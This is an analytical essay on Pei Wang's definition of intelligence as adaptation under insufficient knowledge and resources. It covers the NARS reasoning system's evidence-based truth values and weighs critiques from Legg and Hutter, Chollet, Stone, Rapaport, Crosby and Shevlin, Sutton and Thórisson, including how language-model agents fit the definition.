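Wang's own definition starts from a contrast between ordinary programs, which are designed to work in a way settled in advance as correct, and people, who do their best with whatever they have. In computer science, computation means following a predetermined procedure, or algorithm, that turns each valid input into the right output in a finite number of steps. People face three situations in which this is impossible, and they usually manage. The problem may have no exact statement, as when someone chooses a career. It may be stated exactly, but the solver may not know a procedure for it, as when a child meets long division before anyone has explained it. Or the procedure may take too long, as when a chess player tries to follow every line of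 a game to the end.

Intelligence, in Wang's wording, is "the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment", and the system must do this "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient if the system knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are sufficient if it can afford to carry that procedure out. The Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR, is that an intelligent system normally lacks one or both. Wang breaks it down into three requirements:

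- Finite: the system's speed and memory stay roughly constant, and it has to manage them itself. Every real machine is finite, but few meet the rest of the requirement. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang gives the example of saving a file to a full disk, when the user has to decide how to make room.
- Real-time: new tasks can arrive at any moment, and a solution loses value as time passes. An algorithm that takes three seconds gives nothing to a user who can wait only two, and no better answer to a user who can wait seven.
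- Open: the system accepts any information or task that comes in a form it can read, even if the information contradicts its beliefs or the task is beyond its skills.

Wang assumes that a system is short of knowledge and resources when it begins a task, before it has found a solution, so the system can still complete the task. The assumption also concerns the system's overall situation, so a person who can add two and two without difficulty still satisfies it.

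"Insufficient" is a stricter word than "bounded", Simon's term for the limits on human decision-makers. A pocket calculator has very little memory, but it has enough for every problem it accepts, and it displays an error message for anything larger. A system with bounded resources can always keep within its limits by rejecting what it cannot handle, but an open system does not have that option. Wang adds that Simon's own programs did not meet the stricter standard. The General Problem Solver did not work in real time, and although it used rules of thumb to avoid searching everything, it did not learn or revise those rules.

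Wang's objection to Russell is less convincing. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if it does best, on average, among all the programs a machine can run. Wang replies that NARS, the reasoning system designed to fit the new definition, cannot solve problems by selecting a program from a given set, because it has to build a procedure for each problem out of smaller parts. But in Russell and Subramanian's account the designer selects the program, and NARS is one of the programs a designer could select. The real difference is that Wang requires the system to be open, so its designer does not know what it will meet, whereas a program can be the best on average only once someone has specified the environments and the utility function.

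### Adaptation as an attempt

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean using past experience to predict the future and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands. It happens within the lifetime of one system. Wang does not count evolution as this kind of adaptation, because evolution fits creatures to their surroundings by keeping some chance variations and losing others.

Adaptation is also an attempt, which may fail. Suppose a gardener has recorded the last spring frost for twenty years and plants a week after the latest date on the list. A freak frost then kills the seedlings. The gardener still adapted, because the decision was good given past experience. Wang judges an adjustment by the experience behind it, not by what happens next. Russell and Norvig reason similarly when they call a system rational for doing the right thing given what it knows. Wang calls his standard relative rationality,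 which means doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow.

It follows that intelligence is an advantage only when the environment changes, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide. A fixed procedure is simpler and faster if nothing changes, while if everything changes unpredictably, past experience is useless and no method works.

Counting attempts, however, makes intelligence harder to assess. Success is fairly easy to observe, but to decide whether a failed action was adaptive, an examiner must know what the system had experienced and what conclusions that experience supported. Wang therefore needs a theory of evidence as well as a definition, and NARS includes such a theory.

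### Intelligence against computation

For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, whereas most people would say it is the inability to solve problems. People call such a fixed ability instinct in animals and computation in machines. On this view, a conventional computer has no intelligence at all, however useful it is.

This leads Wang to an unusual defence of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task AI once machines can do it. He argues that solving a problem for the first time takes intelligence, but once programmers have an algorithm for it and computers fast enough to run it, computation is enough, so people are right to stop calling the task AI. By this reasoning, IBM could deny that Deep Blue used AI without having changed the standard for what counts as AI.

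NARS is also a computer program, though, and every program runs by algorithms. Wang (2011), in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, describes the ability to process a task without following a predetermined algorithm. Both can be true because only the small steps are fixed in advance. NARS combines them differently for each problem, depending on the knowledge and time available. Its memory will have changed by the time the same problem comes up again, so it may use different steps and reach a different answer. Someone could write down the steps afterwards and call the record an algorithm, but Wang thinks the record would be useless, since the same situation may never recur.

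A program that keeps a bank balance also answers the same question differently from day to day, so changing answers are not enough for intelligence. Wang's definition therefore has to rely mainly on adaptation. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies in an enormous list. A long enough list could pair every possible history of percepts with the actions that an intelligent being would take. The machine's F would then match the human one, which is enough to satisfy the formula for Principle-AI. Under Wang's definition, however, the machine is not intelligent, because its list is complete and never changes. The definition thus depends on how a system gets from experience to behaviour, which the formula does not include.

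### How NARS weighs evidence

NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. A conventional theorem prover starts with axioms, which it treats as true, and derives conclusions from them. NARS has built-in inference rules, but it acquires nearly all its beliefs about the world from experience and can revise any of them. Some of its inferences are deductive, such as concluding that A is C from the premises that A is B and B is C. Others are uncertain, such as generalizing from examples or guessing at an explanation.

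Each belief therefore needs a record of how well the evidence supports it. NARS attaches a truth value made up of two numbers. If w is the number of relevant observations and w⁺ is the number that support the belief, then

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is the amount of present evidence divided by the amount there would be after one more observation. It is always below 1, because an open system can always receive new evidence.

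Suppose the belief is that the morning bus comes on time. The bus is on time on nine of the first ten days and on only one of the next ten.

| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First ten days | 9/10 = 0.9 | 10/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.91 |
| Next ten days | 1/10 = 0.1 | 10/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.91 |
| All twenty days | 10/20 = 0.5 | 20/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.95 |

The two sets of observations have no days in common, so NARS can combine them by adding the counts. The frequency falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The confidence rises even though the second ten days contradicted the first, because confidence measures how much evidence there is, not how well it agrees. A belief with more evidence is harder to change. One late bus after the first ten days would have lowered the frequency from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82, while one late bus after all twenty lowers it only from 0.5 to 10/21, or about 0.48.

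If the bus company changed its timetable on the eleventh day, 0.5 describes both periods poorly. Someone who noticed the change would ignore the earlier evidence, but the two numbers alone don't show that the timetable changed. Wang refuses to define adaptation by its results because a system can represent the evidence faithfully and still predict badly.

Wang argues that a truth value is not a probability, partly because a probability is a single number, and 0.5 could rest on twenty observations or on none. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a statistician can also keep a range of possible rates for the bus and narrow it as the days pass. A better reason is that probability theory requires a system's beliefs to be consistent. A finite system that must accept contradictory information cannot check all its beliefs, so NARS removes inconsistencies as it finds them and tolerates the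 rest.

NARS works on many tasks at once and cannot follow any of them to its logical end, so it gives each a priority based on experience and divides its time accordingly. Wang says that effects resembling attention and forgetting arise from this sharing of resources, without being programmed individually. Several well-known human biases also appear in NARS. Wang regards them as unavoidable results of adapting under AIKR, and thinks psychologists were wrong to judge them as errors using classical logic and probability theory, which ignore limits on knowledge and time. Wang may be right about some biases, but finding the same bias in a program does not show that no better strategy was available.

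Researchers are still working with NARS. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduces 1,000 reasoning problems in ordinary language, at three levels of difficulty, for programs to translate into Narsese, the system's formal language. A version of NARS then runs the translations, so researchers can check the reasoning as well as the answer. The project shows that NARS can serve as a reasoning tool for other programs, but a fixed set of problems does not test whether a system adapts. NARS also shows that Wang's definition can guide a design, which is part of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, though doubters are still waiting for a system that most people recognize as intelligent.

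### The quarrel with Legg and Hutter

Legg and Hutter thought a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits, and they criticized Wang's for doing so. They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent merely because they had so much power. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

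Neither argument weakens Wang's definition much. A much more powerful computer would still be finite, and an open environment could still present it with tasks it had no time to solve perfectly. The definition excludes only a machine that always has enough resources for any task. Wang requires only that resources fall short and does not count a system as more intelligent for having fewer, so the rat is not the problem it would be if he measured intelligence as achievement per gram of brain.

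The two sides do disagree about AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI has unlimited computing power to consider every possible future, so it is not intelligent by Wang's definition. Wang points out that people do not usually regard examining all the possibilities and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

Legg and Hutter can reply that AIXI is an idealization and that real systems are more intelligent the closer they come to it. Wang accepts that every theory idealizes, but thinks this one removes a defining feature of intelligence. Only a system with limited resources has to decide what to ignore, and adding resources does not necessarily turn it into something like a system with unlimited resources.

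Legg and Hutter also based their definition on those of psychologists, who rarely mention resource limits. Wang has a good explanation. Psychologists use the word "intelligence" mainly to compare people, and all people have limited time and knowledge, so psychologists don't need to mention these limits. Once the comparison includes machines, especially imaginary machines with infinite computing power, a definition has to state them. Every intelligence test that Wang knows of has a time limit, stated or implied.

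Another of Wang's criticisms does not apply to Legg and Hutter's framework. They assume that a program could in principle calculate the probabilities governing any environment. Wang takes this to mean that an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. In their framework, though, the environment responds to the whole history of the agent's actions. An agent can burn down a forest and afterwards find no trees, but it cannot change the rule by which forests burn.

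Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of the Legg-Hutter definition, and claims that it addresses a different problem, not that it is wrong. This view is defensible by Carnap's requirements. The Legg-Hutter measure is more exact than Wang's definition, at least once someone has chosen a reference machine, but Wang's is closer to how people use the word "intelligence", since they still call a mind intelligent when it is short of time.

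### A sorting program, a trained network and a language-model agent

Wang's definition excludes a program that puts lists of names in alphabetical order. The program has a perfect procedure, and enough time and memory to carry it out on the lists people give it. It does not adapt, and sorts its millionth list exactly as it sorted its first. Wang says that most people would not call such a program intelligent either.

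A trained neural network is a less obvious case. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and many developers then fix the weights before releasing it. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, compares systems by their problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), and its rate of change, S′(t). He identifies skill with S and intelligence with S′. For a conventional program, S is constant and S′ is zero. In the usual practice of machine learning, S rises during training and then levels off, so S′ falls to zero. An adaptive system such as NARS never stops learning, and its S′ stays roughly constant above zero. On this view, an image classifier with fixed weights may be more skilful than any human expert and still have no intelligence, though it came closer to having it during training.

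Wang finds support for this in the history of IQ, which was once a child's mental age divided by their actual age and so reflected how fast the child was developing. People start life with fairly similar abilities, so those who can solve more problems have usually learned faster. Computers have no common starting point, so a program built to do well on an IQ test may be unable to learn anything.

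The S′ account is useful but cannot be taken literally. If S′ were constant and positive forever, ability would grow without limit, which is hard to believe of a finite system. Ability would also never fall, yet Wang accepts that adaptation sometimes makes things worse. There is also no single scale for S that covers every kind of problem. Wang accepts this and expects comparisons to produce only a partial ranking, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked against each other. Wang thinks no common benchmark is meaningful for projects that define intelligence very differently.

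Language-model agents are the hardest case. Such an agent uses a language model to take actions as well as to write. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but the agent's behaviour can still change because each step depends on the text in its context, which may include instructions, results of earlier actions and its own notes. If an action fails, the agent can read about the failure and try something else.

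The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions in words, so the agent has to work out the goal and the rules for itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The difference suggests that much of the model's success depended on what it retained from its experience in the environment.

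Wang has been sceptical of language models, but mostly for other reasons. In the 2023 article *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, Wang classes them under Behavior-AI because their makers train them to speak as people do. An intelligent system, in Wang's view, would instead use language to serve its own needs and express its own point of view. Wang also doubted that such models would help much with problems beyond existing human consensus. That doubt now looks wrong if it extends to agents that can master unfamiliar environments.

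In the article, Wang also argues from logic that ChatGPT was imitating reasoning. The step from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C" is valid whatever the letters stand for, but ChatGPT reasoned well on some subjects and badly on others, apparently depending on how much training text it had seen on each. But people also find the same logical problem easier when its subject is familiar, so by this argument they would be imitating reasoning too.

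Two years later, in the talk *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) made the point by distinguishing rules that are beliefs about the world, such as that thunder follows lightning, from rules that are procedures a system carries out when it reasons. Wang argued that language models can learn rules only as beliefs, and that they can solve many reasoning problems but lack what logicians would call a reasoning mechanism. The slides mention agents only in a brief question about which goals they pursue.

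It is still unclear whether an agent that learns within its context meets the definition. It is open, since a user can ask it anything in words. Its context is finite, but whether the agent manages that space itself depends on the software around the model. An agent that finishes one request before looking at the next does not work in real time, while one that can drop a task for something more urgent comes closer. The agent adapts during a session, but it loses what it has learned when the context is cleared unless it saves notes and reads them later.

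Wang could object that the model is still a fixed function from context to output, and therefore only computes. That objection would also exclude NARS, whose built-in rules are a fixed program acting on a changing memory. If NARS adapts because its memory changes with experience, so does an agent that keeps and revises its notes. The two systems then differ only in how much they retain and for how long. In the abstract of the 2019 paper, Wang lists a sharp boundary among the marks of a good definition. His definition clearly separates sorting programs from people, but it does not clearly classify an agent that keeps notes.

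### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Carnap's requirements can also lead to a conclusion different from Wang's. Joseph Chen (2026), of the University of Tokyo, takes them from Wang's paper and uses them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* to look for a definition that allows fair comparisons between people and AI agents. Chen examines six candidates: performance on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, maximizing rewards, adapting to the environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Wang's definition falls under adaptation, as does Legg and Hutter's.

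Chen rates adaptation very good on simplicity and credits it with allowing for non-human intelligence. The main complaint is that it covers too much. Bacteria adapt, tardigrades survive freezing, and some viruses infect several species, but few people would call any of them intelligent. Chen also argues that adaptation concerns responses to present conditions and so neglects planning. Chen is more favourable on exactness. For an animal, adapting means gaining a survival advantage, which does not carry over to a machine, but an examiner can instead check whether a skill learned in one setting works in others, such as whether a system that learned to recognize faces in Japan also recognizes them in Kenya. However, nobody can test a system in every possible environment, because nobody can list them all.

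Several of these points apply to a broader idea of adaptation than Wang's. Tardigrades owe their toughness to evolution, and Wang counts only changes that come from an individual's own experience. Bird migration, another of Chen's examples, is partly instinct, which Wang treats as the opposite of intelligence. Wang's definition also takes planning into account, because he defines adaptation partly as predicting the future. The problem of adding up results over all environments applies to Legg and Hutter's measure, but Wang proposes no such sum.

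The objection that the definition is too broad still has some force, because even simple animals can learn a little from experience. Wang's writings are not quite consistent about animals. *A General Theory of Intelligence* puts most of them in the instinctive category, but the 2019 paper treats animal intelligence as a special case of the definition and says that every animal works under AIKR.

Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six definitions, but not sufficient. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they predict equally well but do not behave equally intelligently. If prediction were enough, a weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent. Chen therefore favours a seventh definition, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from doing so. The benefit has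 to come from acting on the prediction, so luck does not count.

Chen's definition again makes success the standard of intelligence, which Wang had rejected. The gardener whose seedlings died in a freak frost adapted well by Wang's definition, but showed little intelligence on that occasion by Chen's, having neither predicted accurately nor benefited. Benefit is also hard to compare between a person and a machine, a difficulty Chen had noted for rewards. A person playing a puzzle game may care more about enjoying it than about the score, while a machine pursues only the score.

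Chen concludes that the Extended Predictive Hypothesis best satisfies Carnap's requirements. Chen both proposed and judged it, as Wang did with the earlier definition. Wang had warned that researchers weight the four requirements differently. Chen cares most about comparing people with machines, and so heavily penalizes definitions that are hard to test. Wang wanted a goal for designing one kind of system, and so could accept a definition even if no single test can show whether a system meets it.

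## Expert commentary on Wang's definition

Wang's paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, which followed it with a 100-page collection of responses, *Special Issue "On Defining Artificial Intelligence"* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The editors, Dagmar Monett, Colin Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson, invited 110 experts to comment. Twenty accepted, 42 declined and 48 did not answer. Hammer and Lofthouse (2021), in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, mention that the list included researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain. Sixteen commentaries discuss Wang's paper directly, and Wang responded to them in the same issue. Thórisson proposed a change to the definition in an introductory commentary. Roger Schank, Aaron Sloman and Alan Winfield contributed pieces outside the exchange.

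Only 18% of the people invited took part, and the figures do not show why the others did not. Researchers who think definitions are a waste of time had an obvious reason to decline, so the issue may well under-represent that opinion. The editors invited 35 women, but none contributed. If the twenty people who accepted had been drawn at random from the list, the chance of getting no women would have been less than one in 5,000. Several participants also had a personal interest in the debate. Thórisson and Wang had written a paper on learning together in 2019, and Shane Legg and François Chollet had rival definitions.

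Each commentator wrote a few pages on topics of their own choosing rather than answering a common set of questions, so one who never mentions the resource limit has not necessarily accepted it. The commentaries are therefore more useful for their arguments than for counting opinions. Wang already answers many of these arguments in his 2019 paper, some more convincingly than others.

### Whether Wang defined AI or only intelligence

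William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, complained that "On Defining Artificial Intelligence" does not define artificial intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary that shares its title with McCarthy's article, Rapaport (2020) points out that Wang set out to mark off a field of research but defined only the word "intelligence". Rapaport thinks the word "artificial" matters because some philosophers believe that being artificial rules out being intelligent. He reads Searle's argument from biology as making this claim.

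Rapaport would replace both "artificial" and "intelligence" and call the field "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that tries to understand cognition, human or not, in computational terms. Cognition includes belief, emotion, memory, perception, planning and consciousness. The field's main question is how much of cognition is computable. Its working assumption, which echoes the Dartmouth conjecture, is that all of it is. Showing otherwise would take a logical argument, like the proof that no program can tell for every program whether it will finish. Failed attempts would not be enough, because somebody might still find a method that works.

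Wang wrote in his paper that "how to interpret the 'A' is not a big issue", and for his purposes this seems right. His definition of intelligence applies to any information-processing system, so artificial intelligence is the same capacity in a system that people have built. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, also takes "artificial" to mean simply "made by people". Searle would deny that such a machine understands anything, but Wang's definition does not mention understanding.

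Rapaport is still right that defining a capacity does not define a field. Researchers could study intelligence in Wang's sense by building NARS or by running rats through mazes, and his definition does not settle which of these is AI. This matters little when the definition only sets a project's goal, but it matters more when Wang uses it to draw conclusions about the field's borders, such as his claim that AI should not be considered a part of computer science. Rapaport describes Wang's definition as a proposal for how to find computational solutions to cognitive abilities. If that is right, both definitions could be sound, since Rapaport's describes a subject and Wang's describes a way of working on it.

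Wang and Rapaport also disagree about algorithms. Wang contrasts intelligent systems with programs that do something in a predetermined correct way. Rapaport answers that AI researchers have relied on heuristics from the beginning, and that a heuristic is itself an exact algorithm for a slightly different problem, whose solution is good enough for the original one. For example, a delivery company may not have time to find the shortest route through fifty towns, but it can easily follow the rule "always drive to the nearest town not yet visited", which often gives a tolerable route. The rule is a predetermined correct way of solving a problem close to the company's original one.

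This brings Wang's account nearer to Simon's bounded rationality, as Rapaport intended, but it leaves out adaptation. The nearest-town rule gives the same route every morning, even if that route went badly the day before, whereas Wang requires that a system's behavior change with experience. Rapaport also suspects Wang of assuming that a computational AI would need one algorithm for everything, but in the passage Rapaport quotes, Wang describes a system that combines small steps case by case.

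### Whether the definition excludes too much

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts Wang's definition as one among several but rejects any attempt to make it the only one. He holds a "big tent" view, in which many working definitions coexist and researchers may even do without one. He warns that definitions can exclude people, and objects to using a narrow one to dictate what counts as AI. He also sees no need for the separate term "AGI", because AI already includes both narrow and broad research.

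For the field as a whole, Stone prefers a definition from the 2016 report of the Stanford panel, of which he was the lead author. It describes AI as a science and a set of computational technologies. These take inspiration from how human brains and bodies perceive, think and act, but they typically work quite differently. (The same report also adopts Nilsson's definition, which does not mention people.)

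Wang's distinction between dictionary and working definitions answers much of this. A journal can keep accepting papers on whatever AI researchers do while Wang's team works towards adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang also grants in the abstract that each existing definition has theoretical and practical value. But he does not always keep the two kinds of definition separate. He describes the present field as a mixture of several fields that share a name "mainly for historical, rather than theoretical, reasons", and says that traditional computer systems should be taken as unintelligent. These are judgements about other people's work, and Stone has good reason to resist them because names affect funding, as British researchers learned after Lighthill divided up their field.

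Stone's own definition also has boundaries. It is generous to say that the way people use their nervous systems inspired Deep Blue's search method. The definition probably includes Deep Blue, but only because "inspired by" is so loose that almost any program could qualify. Stone can accept this looseness because he wants to keep people in the field, but it would be a serious fault in a definition meant to guide a design.

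He also thinks Wang's definition fails exactness, one of the requirements Wang took from Carnap. The phrase "adapt to its environment" does not by itself imply anything about beliefs, tasks or problems, and the meaning of "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. The need for explanation is a weak complaint, since Legg and Hutter also take many pages to turn their one-sentence definition into a formula. The complaint about "adapt" is stronger because, although Wang's explanation makes the word more precise, people who know only the sentence will read very different things into it, as Chen did with tardigrades.

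### Resilient Experts and Fragile Geniuses

Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin, then at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, were more sympathetic. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they agree that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is an important mark of intelligence. On this view, a nematode worm can thrive without being clever because its goals are simple and its surroundings are stable. They call it a "Resilient Idiot". But they think success at difficult tasks should also count, and they describe two characters whom Wang's definition might leave out.

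The Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. The example given is a navigating bee. It uses landmarks and the sun's position, relies on the polarization of light when the sky is overcast, and tracks its own speed and direction. The bee seems intelligent even though it rarely, if ever, lacks the means to navigate.

The Fragile Genius is a composer who writes beautiful, complex symphonies but cannot reliably get food or clothes without help. Crosby and Shevlin add that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because we would struggle to feed or shelter ourselves without the culture and technology around us. This dependence has freed people to specialize and so produce "quantum mechanics, aeronautical engineering, and the Baked Alaska".

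Wang's paper partly answers the bee example, in a passage that Crosby and Shevlin quote. The assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources applies to a system's overall situation, not to every task, so a bee that navigates easily may still lack knowledge when something new attacks the hive. Crosby and Shevlin reply that one can imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain, and that such an expert would still seem intelligent.

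This imaginary expert is a good test of the definition, but it does not clearly count against Wang. Nobody in an open environment could know enough for every task that might arrive, so the expert must live in a closed one. It then starts to resemble Block's machine, which has a complete list of replies and which many people are unwilling to call intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin would point out that their expert became resilient by devoting considerable resources to acquiring knowledge. But if that is why the expert seems intelligent, Wang can reply that acquiring the knowledge took intelligence but using it no longer does.

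The composer is an easier case for Wang's definition. Writing a symphony is a problem with no exact statement and no known procedure, so the composer works with insufficient knowledge. Failing to buy groceries does not change that, because Wang defines adaptation as an attempt. But the definition gives no way to say that this composer is more intelligent than a dull one who tries equally hard. Crosby and Shevlin's proposal to give task difficulty some weight would help with that comparison.

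Crosby and Shevlin also defend deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Wang had suggested that many machine-learning algorithms conflict with his assumption because they aim at an optimal solution. Crosby and Shevlin reply that researchers often use these algorithms where the assumptions behind the optimality proofs do not hold. For example, the proofs commonly assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, which it rarely can in practice. They admit that the networks sometimes forget everything they have learned, and that lifelong learning remained a distant goal.

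This correction is fair, since a proof about ideal conditions does not show that a program actually runs under them. Hammer and Lofthouse, who develop a version of NARS and so have a stake in the debate, identify a deeper difference. A typical reinforcement learner learns which responses bring the most reward, and if the rewards change, it has to learn new responses. An animal that found a stream while looking for food, by contrast, can go straight back to it when thirsty. NARS stores beliefs separately from goals for this reason. But this criticism applies to one common design and does not show that reinforcement learning as such falls outside Wang's definition.

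### Goals and who sees them

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, preferred McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton (2020) tries to clarify what it means for a system to have a goal. A person living in a house can see its thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a person repairing it has to treat it as a mechanism and gets no help from talk of goals. Sutton concludes that having a goal depends partly on the observer. He counts a system as achieving goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He made much the same argument in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), borrowing the idea from Daniel Dennett.

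Under Sutton's definition, Deep Blue had a goal from Kasparov's point of view, because the best way to predict its moves was to ask which move would win. An engineer looking for a faulty chip did not need to think of it as having a goal. This makes the definition easy to apply, but it also produces its own version of the AI effect, because a system can stop being intelligent without changing, just because somebody has come to understand how it works.

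Legg, who also wrote one of the commentaries, had defended goals on different grounds years earlier. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argued that an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences if the agent had no objective. Their later measure therefore scores an agent by the rewards it earns.

Wang's definition does not mention goals, but his explanation of adaptation comes close. A system adapts partly by using limited resources to meet unlimited demands, and a demand is much like a goal. A definition can also easily include both resource limits and goals. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Ray Kurzweil's definition of intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The main dispute is over whether the system has to succeed.

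Wang is right that one failure proves little, since a freak frost can ruin a careful gardener's seedlings. But a gardener who loses the seedlings in fifteen springs out of twenty, while the neighbours lose theirs in two, is probably making poor use of past experience. Without looking at results, an examiner would find it very hard to tell good adaptation from bad. Wang can therefore keep success out of the definition, but he needs it as evidence, which gives Sutton and Legg much of what they want. Unlike their definitions, Wang's treats the difference between a program with a fixed strategy and one that learned its strategy as important in itself, even when both achieve the same goals equally well.

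### How fast a system learns

François Chollet, then at Google, also took part. He posted *On the Measure of Intelligence* in November 2019, while the editors were accepting commentaries. The paper defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed (Chollet, 2019). The definition is meant to avoid crediting a system for skills that its designers built in or that it gained only through enormous amounts of practice.

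*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) compares Chollet's view with Wang's. Chollet expects an intelligent agent to generalize to "unknown unknowns across an unknown range of tasks and domains". The paper accepts this but prefers Wang's sense of "adapt", which involves summarizing past experience and allocating limited resources. Wang's requirement that a system be open, meaning it must accept tasks nobody prepared it for, covers much of what Chollet means by generality.

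The definition covers efficiency less well. Suppose a person learns to play a new board game well after 20 games, while a program reaches the same level after 20,000. Both have adapted, and Wang's definition does not rank one above the other. After the exchange, Wang moved closer to Chollet by identifying intelligence with the rate at which problem-solving ability changes. But this is a rate per unit of time. If the program plays a thousand games in the time the person plays one, Wang's rate is the same for both. Chollet's definition favours the person, who needs only a thousandth as much experience.

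Wang might say that time and experience are both resources a system has to manage, so a full account would include both. That would meet the objection, but it would also require a rule for trading one against the other. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes Chollet's measure, along with the Legg-Hutter measure, as highly subjective because both treat intelligence as a property of software, which acts on the world only through whatever interprets it.

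### Thórisson's amendment

Thórisson called Wang's definition the most important one proposed to date, because it singles out what a mind does when it meets something new. Even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting details for anyone to plan every response in advance, so an intelligent system has to keep producing new programs for itself. But Thórisson objected to the word "adaptation", which can also describe sand taking the shape of a bucket, or species producing many variations, of which only some survive. He argued that thought differs because it uses reasoning to rule out bad ideas before trying them. For example, a buyer who hears that a pair of rollerblades lets people walk through walls can reject the claim without testing it, because footwear has never been known to change how solid a person is.

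He therefore proposed that intelligence is "discretionarily constrained adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources". "Discretionarily" means that the system itself, or somebody else, can add arbitrary constraints to how it adapts. For example, a person can do the dishes with the added constraint of not breaking any, or of finishing before noon. People also invent constraints, as when a teacher decides to finish grading by midday to leave the afternoon free for writing. Natural evolution cannot take on such constraints.

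Wang's paper already excludes both of Thórisson's examples. Sand is not an information-processing system, and the evolution of species is excluded because Wang counts only adaptation within the lifetime of a single system. The amendment thus mainly moves part of Wang's explanation into the definition, where readers are more likely to see it. This is somewhat useful because readers often misread "adaptation".

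Thórisson's definition does not separate evolution from intelligence quite as cleanly as he hoped. Engineers use evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that generate many designs, keep the best and vary them again, and they can add any constraint they like, such as a maximum weight for a bridge. These programs meet the definition unless a system must also be able to invent constraints of its own. Thórisson does require this in his explanation, but the word "discretionarily" does not make it clear, so his definition also depends on the pages that follow it.

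### One intelligence or many

Stone's commentary on Wang's definition took a similar line to Winfield's *Intelligence Is Not One Thing*, which was not part of the exchange. Stone noted that people now speak of spatial and emotional intelligence, and he thought AI likewise needed investigation from many perspectives. He rejected the idea that researchers need a definition to know how to build an AI, arguing that AI is not a single thing that anyone could build. For the same reason, he wanted governments to make policy for particular technologies in particular sectors.

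A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develops the case against measuring intelligence on a single scale. If AI systems have an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses, even a very capable one may fail at something that looks obvious. Such a failure would not rule out outstanding general intelligence, nor would a high score on an IQ test prove broad abilities.

Wang can accept nearly all of this, since he does not expect a single ranking of all systems either. He claims that one principle lies behind the variety. A person good with maps and a person good with people may both be adapting with limited knowledge, much as a hawk and a mole are both products of natural selection. Evidence that abilities vary therefore does not refute him, but he still has to show that the principle explains the varied abilities, which a definition alone cannot do.

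Wang had warned that solving different aspects of cognition separately would leave AI fragmented. Rapaport doubted that the field needed such unity. He answered that modules could work under a central coordinator, and that fragmentation had not seriously held back mathematics or physics. The comparison with mathematics is not very reassuring, because algebra and geometry do not have to work together to control a single machine. The coordinator is a better answer, though someone would have to build one to show that it is enough.

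Stone doubted the value of definitions more than the other commentators did. Wang had written that a well-defined concept stops hidden assumptions from misguiding a project. Stone agreed that a definition can focus research, but would not call research misguided merely because it is not closely tied to one. Wang answered that such researchers have a definition anyway and reveal it in their choices. Even if that is true, it does not show that writing the definition down would improve their work.

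### What the commentators wanted a definition for

The commentators disagreed about the purpose of a definition as well as its wording. Stone wanted a description of a field that would keep people in it. Rapaport wanted the field's central question, and doubted that any one-sentence definition could do more than give a quick overview. Chollet wanted something to measure. Crosby and Shevlin tested Wang's wording against how people talk about animals and human experts.

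These purposes explain why they sometimes objected to opposite features of the same sentence. Stone criticized Wang's definition for needing pages of explanation. Thórisson thought that working definitions of complicated things should often be longer, because a short one may leave out something essential. A psychologist who defined cognitive development as the difference in a person's abilities between two dates, for example, would compare test scores and never study how the mind grows. Thórisson likened a working definition to a searchlight that researchers point at the most important parts of a subject before they understand the whole, and he expected them to replace the definition as they learned more.

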